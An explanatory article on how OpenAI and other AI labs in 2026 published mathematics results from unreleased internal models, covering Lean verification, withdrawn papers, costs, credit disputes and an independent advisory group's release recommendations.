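# How AI labs release research results, open the models behind them and fund experts to understand them

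## How did AI labs come to have research results from models nobody else could use?

In 2026 several AI companies published research results, mostly in mathematics, from models that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accounted for most of the prominent cases. In its largest release, on 6 October 2026, it put 722 mathematics manuscripts online, promised money to help experts understand them, and said it would release the model behind them later. Mathematicians could read the proofs, but they could not ask the model questions or try it on related problems.

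A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and may write computer code, draft letters and prove theorems. Companies that develop frontier models are usually called labs. An internal model is one that only its developer's staff, and perhaps a few invited outsiders, can use. Every model starts out internal while the lab trains it, tests it and adds safeguards, and the lab may never release it to the public. A lab's strongest model is therefore often one that outsiders have not seen.

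### Why labs try unfinished models on open problems

While a model is still in training, its developers want to know how good it is getting. They usually test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, but those answers may be in the model's training data. Open problems, which nobody has yet solved, avoid this. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built a test from 68 open problems in mathematics, none of which had a known solution as of August 2026. The group expects this protection to fade as solutions are published and then enter training data. Open problems are also hard enough that scores have room to rise. For the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, contributors guessed how long the mathematician best placed to solve each one would need, working full time, for an even chance of success. The guesses ranged from one to four weeks for the easiest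 problems to three to ten years for the hardest.

Benchmarks also miss parts of research, such as choosing the right abstraction or coping with a vaguely worded problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives this as a reason for testing models on research questions. In February, the company ran an internal model, still in training, on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that leading experts had assembled from their own research. The model solved two at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more over the following days. OpenAI initially thought another attempt was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Checking can go wrong even in mathematics, which OpenAI (2026) recommended as a testbed because its problems are precise and its proofs can be checked.

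When a model passes this kind of test, its developer has a theorem that other people want, whereas a benchmark only produces a score. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the October release, presents tests of internal models as a way to build tools for scientists faster, but the lab has the theorem before those tools are ready.

Publishing a theorem and releasing the model that proved it are separate decisions, because a proof gives readers one argument, while access to the model gives users all its abilities, including some that have nothing to do with mathematics. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the company's published rules on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. The rating meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown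 flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them with no person guiding each step. The model therefore needed stronger safeguards, but the rating had no bearing on whether a proof about packing spheres was fit to publish, and OpenAI had by then published ten of Astra's proofs.

### How a mathematical result normally reaches other people

Mathematicians have established norms for announcing a discovery. The author posts a preprint, a version of the paper that anyone can read before a journal has vetted it, and submits the paper for peer review, in which a journal asks other specialists to examine it. If the work is a significant advance, the author also travels to give talks and answers colleagues' questions. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out these norms. It comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence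 (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who work independently of the labs and are hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In their account, an author must understand the argument, have verified it personally, and take full responsibility for the paper's contents.

Much of the system depends on that last requirement. A reader who finds a gap knows whom to ask, and a student who wants to extend the method can learn it from the person who devised it. AGMAI observed that when a machine writes a proof, the person who requested it may be unable to understand it, verify it or answer for it.

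Computers can do some of the verifying. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof so that a computer can check every step. Formalisation means rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language. The word "sorry" marks a step left unproved, so a finished Lean proof doesn't contain it.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that a complete Lean proof gives very strong assurance that the formal statement is true, but people still have to confirm that it is the statement mathematicians had in mind. If someone formalises the definition of a fluid slightly wrongly, the computer will certify a true theorem about the wrong thing. Unlike a good talk, a Lean check doesn't explain why the argument works, so it replaces part of the referee's job but very little of the author's.

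### Ten results from an unreleased Astra

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of a given number of points in the plane. Quanta Magazine later described the result as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. By the end of the summer, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a comparable result. Axios' *AI is changing math* reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had made a major improvement on decades-old work connected with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that was still open at the time. About 60 copies of the model worked together for a day and a half.

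OpenAI's next announcement, on 1 August, was much broader. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results from an internal version of Astra on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade.

| Subject | The question | What the new proof gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sphere packing | How much of a high-dimensional space can equal balls fill without overlapping? | A lower ceiling on the density |
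| Binary and spherical codes | How many codewords can a list hold if every two must differ in at least a set number of places? | A far lower ceiling |
| Non-sofic groups | Is there an infinite group (a system of operations that one can combine and undo) that finite structures cannot approximate? | Yes |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Can one always recover certain groups from an algebra built out of them? | No |
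| Arithmetic circuits | How many additions and multiplications does it take to compute the permanent, a particular sum of products from a square table of numbers? | New minimum counts |
| Quantum parallel repetition | If two players who share quantum particles must win many copies of an uncertain game at once, how fast do their chances shrink? | Exponentially fast |
| Closest vector problem | How hard is it to find the point of a many-dimensional grid nearest to a given target? | Hard even when a rough answer will do |
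| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | How large can a convex shape be if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it? | The exact maximum in every dimension |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | How many points can one join in pairs, using a fixed number of colours, before a one-coloured triangle becomes unavoidable? | A number that grows faster than exponentially with the colours |
| Extremal numbers | How many links can a network have while avoiding certain patterns? | Answers to two questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős |

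People at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model, which then formalised each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) counted 249 pages of manuscript and found no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in the Lean files, which OpenAI published under an open licence. The company also added a narration of how the model had reached each solution. In a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the model had reconstructed these narrations from unpublished reasoning records. He thought the release was decently transparent but wanted OpenAI to publish the prompts as well.

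Contrary to custom, OpenAI's staff took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs without claiming to have devised them. OpenAI explained that putting a human name on a wholly machine-made argument would misrepresent how it came about. The staff therefore answer for the paper, as authors usually do, but this doesn't settle who can explain it. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of the quantum repetition theorem in 2016, presumed that the new proof was right. It started where his own paper had left off. He expected that he could check the calculations, perhaps in an afternoon, but would still not know why anyone would have thought of the approach.

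OpenAI also estimated in the announcement that the tokens (the fragments of text by which labs meter the use of a model) needed to solve all ten problems would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the rates for its model Sol. Willison mistakenly reported this as the cost of each solution, which inflates the total tenfold. The $2,000 does understate the full cost of the work, because it covers only the search for these ten solutions and leaves out the development of Astra and attempts at other problems. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI did not give the number of these problems in the announcement, so nobody outside the company could work out a success rate.

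At least half of the ten results owed less to OpenAI's unreleased model, Astra, than the announcement suggested. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger thezvi, includes a report from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Within a day, he had solved five of the ten problems with Claude Fable, a model already in public use, using a generic prompt and no internet access. He had the large advantage of knowing that a machine could solve these problems, which OpenAI had to find out by trying. Still, thezvi argued that OpenAI could have given Sol the same problems and a similar budget for comparison. Without such a control, outsiders could not tell how much came from a better model and how much from the decision to try these problems.

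### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, the public version. The company had not yet announced Astra, which Willison (2026) covered on 3 September. The stronger model had no public name. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented the stronger model's first major result.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft, weather and blood flow. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can, according to these equations, reach unlimited speed within a finite time. The proof shows that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.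 Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described it as only the second of the seven to be solved. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that someone else had settled two of the prize problems. It assigned groups of agents, which are copies of the model that can run code and exchange messages, to every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in roughly 50 hours. The company then moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. It also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the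 start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise the result in Lean and check it.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave Quanta Magazine an estimate of several million dollars for the computing cost, more than a thousand times the August figure, though the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing. Even with access to this model, a university mathematician could not have paid for the same search.

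The rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with AI models, including OpenAI's. They published about twelve hours before OpenAI did. They had planned to spend longer making the write-up readable, but published early after word of their progress reached the company. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, which he called "AI slop". He also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denied that either had seen the work before its release and recognised the pair's priority on one of the fluid problems. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described a resulting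 worry about whether researchers can safely use a lab's tools on unpublished ideas. Both teams had relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain.

### More than a hundred results without details

OpenAI had published a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem that others could examine. On 21 September, it reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. This time it gave no details of the results.

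On the same day, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) announced that it had formed and that its immediate task was to advise OpenAI on how to release what the company said was a large number of significant results. The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September.

At the start of October, OpenAI still had not released the model or the new proofs. A mathematician halfway through work on a famous problem could not find out whether OpenAI already had the answer.

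## What did OpenAI publish in October 2026, and what did it hold back?

On 6 October 2026, at 6 p.m. US Eastern time, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. The manuscripts came from the internal model that had settled the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier, and many had accompanying Lean files.

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 result families, each a group of papers about one problem or its consequences. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, lists 73 papers in 40 theoretical computer science families and 50 papers in 37 combinatorics families. Many families have only one paper, while others have several that a human author might well have announced separately.

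*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, and that the model settled special cases in another 27%. That is about 234 complete solutions and 100 partial ones, with some other kind of progress on the rest. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, single cases that show a conjecture is false. Most of the others are general arguments, which tend to be longer and harder to check.

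### From prime numbers to board games

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a labelling puzzle. Every point in a network must have one label from a fixed list, and every link has a rule that allows exactly one label at one end for each label at the other. The best labelling satisfies nearly all the rules in some networks and hardly any in others. Khot conjectured that telling these two kinds of network apart is as hard as a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

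The model's proof gives a quick way to turn any instance of 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle from that class, into such a network. If the puzzle has a solution, some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the links. If it has none, no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ. The proof works for any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, however small, so a fast method for telling the networks apart would also solve 3SAT quickly. Computer scientists care about this because it limits how well any fast program can approximate the best answer to many practical optimisation problems. Other papers in the same family prove some of these limits without relying on the conjecture, including one for Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the divide.

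The Unique Games proof has a Lean certificate, so the day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he was fairly sure it was right. But it appeared to him that no human had yet understood this proof or almost any of the others.

Another result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Since the 1960s, the best methods had needed about n log n steps for a list of n numbers. The October manuscript lowers this to about n(log n)^0.9999999999999, though Aaronson says the number of 9s is approximate. With that exponent, the saving for a list of a million numbers is less than one step in a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson expected no practical use for it. The result matters because it shows that n log n is not the minimum, and a companion paper shows the same for multiplying large whole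 numbers.

The result that drew the most attention concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which the function equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, still open at the time of the release, says that the real part is always exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin, narrowing regions at the edges of this range. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and because the zeros are symmetric around 1/2, none has a real part below 1/8 either.

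This tightens the limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given x. The error is now at most roughly x to the power 7/8. For an 80-digit x, that is a number of about 70 digits, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would bring it down to about 40. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes Rutgers University mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that the same work from a human "would be an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics.

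Some other entries are much easier to state. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a proof that five colours are not enough to paint the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ in colour. Mathematicians already knew that seven colours suffice, so the minimum is now six or seven. Another entry, "Snaky in 21 Maker moves", is about a game similar to noughts and crosses in which the first player tries to complete a snake-shaped piece of six squares.

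### One prompt and three hours

The October results took much less computing than the Navier–Stokes proof, for which OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once. Steve Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the new results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI put the average computing effort at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, an expensive tier of its chatbot that works on a question for longer.

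Leech and colleagues converted this into between 1 million and 20 million tokens, and then, "very very roughly", into $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI's own estimate for the ten August results works out at about $200 each, within that range. At those prices, a university department could afford to ask the model its own questions. For most of these problems, the obstacle for outside mathematicians was therefore access to the model, not the cost of running it.

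The zeta-function result, the most celebrated theorem in the collection, is a poor guide to what one prompt can do. OpenAI acknowledged in the repository that it had not come from the standard procedure, according to Leech and colleagues, who inferred that it needed far more than three hours.

### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. This was an improvement on August, when it gave no such number. The 372 are 9.3% of 4,000, and the full solutions alone are about 5.9%, but both percentages are easy to misread.

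A family can cover more than one problem. The family with the Unique Games proof also has separate papers on Max-Cut and on Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. If all three were on OpenAI's list, the model solved three problems, but the family counts as one. The number of solved problems could then be well above 372. OpenAI may also have left out proofs it couldn't check in time, so the absence of a paper doesn't prove the model failed.

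The choice of problems matters even more. Leech and colleagues point out that the October rate is far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but a list with more hard problems would produce such a drop even if the model had become no weaker. Without the list, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 4,000 were famous conjectures, obscure questions from the ends of papers, or a mixture. Leech and colleagues report that the collection includes apparent proofs for 90 of 500 problems on a ranking of the most important open problems in mathematics. AI models rather than mathematicians drew up that ranking, but the result suggests that the model did not solve only easy problems.

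The rate also depends on effort. In most cases, the model worked from one prompt for a few hours. More attempts, or a team of agents, might have solved some of the others.

The number of attempts helps in estimating the cost, because OpenAI's average of three hours covers only its results, not the failed attempts. If those took as long, the company used about 12,000 hours of Pro thinking, or about 32 hours for each family it published. At the rough prices Leech and colleagues gave, the whole search would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The upper end is close to the several million dollars OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem alone.

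### What the Lean files cover

Two figures circulated for the share of the collection that a computer had checked. Leech and colleagues give 42%, which refers to main results with a complete Lean proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives about 45%, which is the share of papers that came with some Lean code, or about 325 of the 722. That code may prove the theorem in the paper's title or only a step towards it.

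The difference matters for individual papers. In a post on the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a closer count by Xena, which found 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not even state the main theorem of the paper, let alone prove it. (The 290 doesn't match the 325 papers, perhaps because Xena was counting theorems in one case and papers in the other.)

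Xena's example is a manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The manuscript settles the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Xena considered the corollary impressive in its own right. But a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean" would think that a computer had checked the whole paper, which OpenAI never claimed. Xena's impression was that OpenAI published while some formalisations were unfinished and included whatever it had. OpenAI promised to add more as it obtained them.

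Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's view that the results already verified in Lean are "all but certain to be correct". That is fair where the Lean file states the right theorem, which is much easier to confirm for some results than for others. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the zeta-function result takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, so there is little room for a mistake or a trick. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check for this result. But Xena wrote on 12 November that nobody had yet systematically tested the whole collection in the ways one should test Lean code from an AI.

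More than half of the papers had no Lean code. According to the repository's introduction, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

### Three withdrawals in a day

The warning proved right on 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, citing the repository's log of changes, that a sign error (a plus in place of a minus or the reverse) invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others relied. One of the withdrawn papers dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is also a Millennium Prize Problem. None of the three had a Lean formalisation.

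A sign error, one of the most common mistakes in mathematics, invalidated three papers because some of the model's results depended on others. Human mathematicians also build on earlier results, but usually after colleagues have had months or years to check them. In the October release, the earlier results and everything that depended on them were published on the same evening.

A more prominent result in the collection has the same structure. Hilbert's tenth problem, in its version for fractions, is whether a single algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that the answer for whole numbers is no. The model extended that answer to fractions in a 62-page paper, which depends on two other new theorems from the release, according to Leech and colleagues. Nobody had confirmed either theorem by 10 October. If either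 failed, the argument about Hilbert's problem would be incomplete, even if the paper itself contained no errors. Four other papers in the collection cite the zeta-function theorem, but that theorem has a Lean proof.

OpenAI had also repaired some papers without withdrawing them. Leech and colleagues counted 14 such papers within four days of the release, and considered this normal for mathematics at this level. As of 12 November, Xena still reported three withdrawals. Three out of 722 papers would be a remarkably low error rate if experts had read most of the others closely. That was very unlikely five weeks after the release, since Scientific American had expected the reading to take months.

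OpenAI expected the papers to change, so it released the repository with protocols for revising and citing them. The folders for individual manuscripts have dates in their names, which helps readers show which version they are citing. OpenAI still owns the repository and decides what is added or removed, but it said it was looking into alternatives hosted by the mathematical community.

### What stayed inside the company

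OpenAI's largest omission was the model that found the proof. According to TechSpot, some mathematicians questioned whether they could build on the findings at all without access to it. They could ask a public model instead, but it would have to work out the argument from the text, as they did, because it had not found the proof itself.

OpenAI also withheld most of the record of how the model had worked. It published summaries of the reasoning for ten results, under 3% of the families. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only those ten. They objected that the repository presents the summaries as "reasoning traces". A trace would be the model's own working, including wrong turns, while the published documents are compressed accounts of it. This matters to readers who want to know how the model came upon an idea, because a summary can make the search look much more direct than it was.

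For the problems the model failed to solve, OpenAI offered statistics on how many it had attempted. A mathematician can't learn from a total whether her own problem was among them. If she knew the model had tried it for three hours and failed, she would have some evidence that the problem is hard for machines, and perhaps a reason to keep working on it. Researchers also need the failures to study where the model is weak.

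The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) added the system's design to the list in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*. OpenAI had not explained its architecture, its training, or whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it until Lean accepted it. Marcus argued that outsiders therefore could not judge whether the same ability would carry over to fields where no program can check the answer. The system might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might depend on Lean and artificially generated training data and work only in mathematics. Marcus admitted that he wrote in haste, and he went too far in claiming that "We know nothing about the failure rate", since OpenAI had given the number of attempts. His point about generality still holds, because "a single prompt to a single agent" describes what a person typed, not what the agent then did for three hours.

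OpenAI said it drew on the advisory group's recommendations in preparing the release, but TechSpot reported that it did not accept the request to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. The company also made two promises about what was still missing from the release.

First, OpenAI said it would fund "workshops, conferences, and special programs around the understanding of major results produced by AI". It did not specify an amount or recipients, and the only date it gave was "the near future". A $15 million programme with the Simons Foundation and Anthropic followed within the month.

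OpenAI was more guarded about releasing the model. It wrote that it was "working to responsibly release the model that produced these results", and that it wanted to give scientists direct access to its most advanced capabilities. It did not explain in the announcement what "responsibly" would require, who would get access first, or what might lead it to delay the release. Mathematicians who read the announcement on 6 October could start work on the proofs that day, but they could not plan for when they would have the model.

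## What should a lab disclose about a result that nobody yet understands?

A week before OpenAI put its 722 manuscripts online, the advisory group published recommendations on how labs should release mathematics that nobody understands. OpenAI said it drew on the recommendations. The group could not enforce them, but they are specific enough to compare with what OpenAI did.

### How the advisory group came about

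On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration that using famous open problems as AI benchmarks damages mathematics. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. They declined and organised independently as AGMAI because they "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI", according to AGMAI member Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). On its website, AGMAI says more diplomatically that the founders chose independence in agreement with the company.

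The founders invited others to join, which brought the group to nine:

- François Charles (ENS-PSL, Paris)
- Camillo De Lellis (Institute for Advanced Study)
- Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge)
- Martin Hairer (EPFL and Imperial College London)
- Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley)
- Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford)
- Ravi Vakil (Stanford)
- Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study)
- Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard)

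The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence said it would publish its recommendations and advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Its members accept no payment for the work.

OpenAI said in September that its model's progress had led to internal discussions about how best to inform mathematicians so that the field could prepare and adapt. *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* (Сизов, 2026) reported that OpenAI would let members of its mathematics advisory group speak publicly, choose their own colleagues and offer unrequested advice, but that they would not advise the company on how fast to proceed in mathematics. OpenAI was asking for help with its announcements, while the signatories of the declaration objected to the way labs were using open problems.

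People immediately speculated about whether the group was independent. The day after the announcement, Hairer (2026) replied in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI had not initially contacted all the members, that only the nine members took part in their conversations, and that the Institute for Advanced Study provided their legal, computing and communications support. Members had signed nothing that restricted what they said in public or whom they consulted, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

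Hairer conceded that nine people could not represent the full range of opinion among mathematicians, that labs could ignore the advice, and that it was naive to expect them not to use it for publicity. He joined anyway, mainly because mathematicians had complained about how labs published and could hardly refuse to answer when a lab asked how to do better. Refusing would also have let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites". Сизов wrote that De Lellis was the only member who had signed the September declaration. This appears to be a mistake, since Hairer quotes its closing words as something "we" say and thought it would be hypocritical of him to stay away.

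Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, was not persuaded. He wrote that if the companies had the slightest interest in academic standards, they could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them. OpenAI already employed mathematicians, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain its earlier lapses. But employees answer to the company, and they would have found it hard to publish a list of demands that outsiders could hold it to.

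Hairer's concern about publicity was reasonable. OpenAI mentioned the group near the top of its October announcement. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) accused the company of claiming legitimacy from its advisers after ignoring their first request, which was to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. OpenAI also said it had drawn on the group's "advice" and its "public recommendations", which suggests that some of the advice was private. If so, outsiders can compare the release only with the public recommendations.

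### What the group recommended

The group opened its survey on 21 September and published its recommendations eight days later. The survey covered one situation, in which OpenAI had announced that it had many results without giving details. AGMAI reported that a "clear plurality" of the more than 600 respondents supported the recommendations, which could mean less than half. Respondents chose to take part, so people with strong views were probably overrepresented. The survey is decent evidence that the recommendations reflected more than the preferences of nine people, but weaker evidence of what mathematicians in general want. In a Mastodon post the morning after, Capucci (2026) approved of the recommendations, including the group's decision to begin by asking labs not to do this kind of work at all.

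Three principles underlie the recommendations:

- A lab that produces significant mathematical results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible.
- A lab that releases results before people understand them must make sure that understanding follows, and must support that work with money.
- The understanding must develop within the mathematical community, without direction from the lab.

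Delay harms researchers who may be working on a problem that a lab's model has already solved. The second principle keeps a lab from taking credit for a theorem and leaving others to pay for making sense of it. The third guards against the risk that a lab directing this work could steer mathematicians towards the questions that matter most to the lab, though the group says only that the process must remain "organic and community led".

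If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group considers the traditional customs of a preprint, peer review and talks enough, because readers have a person who can explain the argument even if AI found it. If no one does both, the group wants the lab to follow five additional norms when it first releases the result, and then to support the work of understanding it.

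OpenAI's staff took responsibility for the ten August proofs, but under the group's rule a paper that nobody fully understands still needs the extra disclosure.

### How the October release compares

The five norms mostly require the lab to do work an author would normally do, or to provide information an author would normally have. Several norms have more than one part, and OpenAI did better on some parts than others.

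| What the group asked for | Mark | What OpenAI did in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Search the literature and cite the papers that introduced each idea | Partly met | At least some solutions draw on identifiable earlier papers; OpenAI promised better citations in future releases |
| 1. Write each proof as a conventional, readable paper | Partly met | OpenAI published manuscripts for all 372 families, but promised better exposition in future |
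| 2. Use a scholarly repository that no lab controls | Not met | OpenAI owns the GitHub repository |
| 2. Record later changes | Met | OpenAI published rules for revisions and a history file |
| 3. Name the model | Not met | OpenAI called it only "an internal frontier model" |
| 3. Give the prompts and a reasoning summary for each result | Partly met | Leech and colleagues found both for only ten results |
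| 3. Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Partly met | OpenAI gave an average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| 4. Formalise as far as possible and state clearly what remains unchecked | Partly met | 42% of the main results had a complete Lean proof; OpenAI gave a general warning about the rest |
| 5. Explain how the problems were chosen | Not met | OpenAI gave no explanation in its announcement |
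| 5. Say how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | Partly met | OpenAI gave a total of about 4,000 attempts, without sorting them by difficulty |

The advisory group wanted the prompts and reasoning summaries for every result, so "partly met" is a generous rating for that request. The group does not appear to have published its own assessment of the release.

### Citations and readable papers

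A lab can use current models to improve a rough draft substantially with little effort, so the group wants this done before release, "rather than left to mathematicians afterwards". If the lab doesn't do it, ten specialists who read the paper could each lose a week decoding strange terminology.

The group applies the usual citation standard in mathematics to AI, so a lab should cite the paper that introduced an idea even if the model found the idea independently. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that AI output "often includes plagiarism". A model may reproduce an argument from its training data without any record of the source, and its developers may be unable to tell whether it did so or found the argument independently. The lab doesn't need to settle that question, because the group's rule calls for a citation either way.

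Citations also help people understand a proof. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first responses to the October release. One of them, Roman Sauer, found a favourite technique of his in two of the model's solutions. It replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat when seen close up, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. Sauer had used the technique in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another. The solutions cite both papers, for problems 207 and 335, which Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". A reader puzzled by that step can look up the papers or write to their authors. However, one mathematician's experience of two problems is weak evidence about the citations in the other manuscripts.

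The group wants papers with friendly introductions and precise statements rather than pages of "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology". It accepts that models may write less well than a good human author, but still expects the lab to do its best. OpenAI has promised to improve the citations, exposition and presentation of future releases, which comes close to admitting that the October papers needed more work.

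This work takes time, and the group also wants results released as soon as possible. The computing was probably affordable. At the rough prices that Leech and colleagues gave, rewriting all 372 families would cost between about $37,000 and $372,000, even if rewriting a result took as much computing as finding it. That is far less than the Navier–Stokes proof cost. Checking the new versions is a more likely obstacle, because a model can introduce a mistake while making a proof easier to read. This risk is smaller for papers whose main theorem has a complete Lean proof, since the theorem stays verified even if the new prose contains a mistake, so OpenAI could have improved those papers first.

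A lab can also publish twice, posting the model's original output at once, with a clear label, and adding a readable version a few weeks later. The group strongly encourages labs to release the original output alongside the cleaned-up paper. Publishing the original first would mean that a researcher who urgently needed to know whether a problem was solved would not have to wait for the rewrite. A public promise of a second version might also have spared Buckmaster some embarrassment over the hurried September paper for which he apologised.

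### A repository outside the lab's control

Mathematicians build on one another's theorems for decades. If one of them cites a result from the October release, a reader in 2050 should be able to find the same text under the same reference. The group wants a scholarly repository with a permanent identifier for each paper and a record of every later change. It would also like readers to be able to comment there, which would help when a paper has no author to contact.

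OpenAI controls the repository, so whether the papers stay available and unaltered depends on its goodwill, and its priorities may change. Before the release, Hairer had complained about mathematical results on "privately controlled websites". OpenAI keeps a public file with the history of the collection, and nobody has accused it of improperly removing or altering papers.

OpenAI didn't explain why it had not used a community-hosted archive from the start. Perhaps no existing archive was ready to take 722 machine-written papers in one evening, many with arguments nobody could explain. Two weeks later, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and recommended that the community build "connected, curated mathematical repositories", according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). They also wanted publication formats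 for databases, interactive work and exposition. If mathematicians still had to build much of this, OpenAI had some excuse for using GitHub at first, but that excuse will weaken as alternatives appear.

The group also asked labs not to use mathematical results as "marketing vehicles" for their models, because the practice burdens mathematicians. It is hard to say whether OpenAI complied, because announcing the proof of a famous theorem advertises the model that produced it, whatever the lab intends.

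### Prompts, reasoning and trade secrets

When a human proves a theorem, colleagues can ask where the idea came from. Since there is no such person to ask about a model's proof, the group wants labs to publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and an estimate of the cost. The name lets readers tell which results came from the same system, and the time and cost give them an idea of whether a university could afford similar work.

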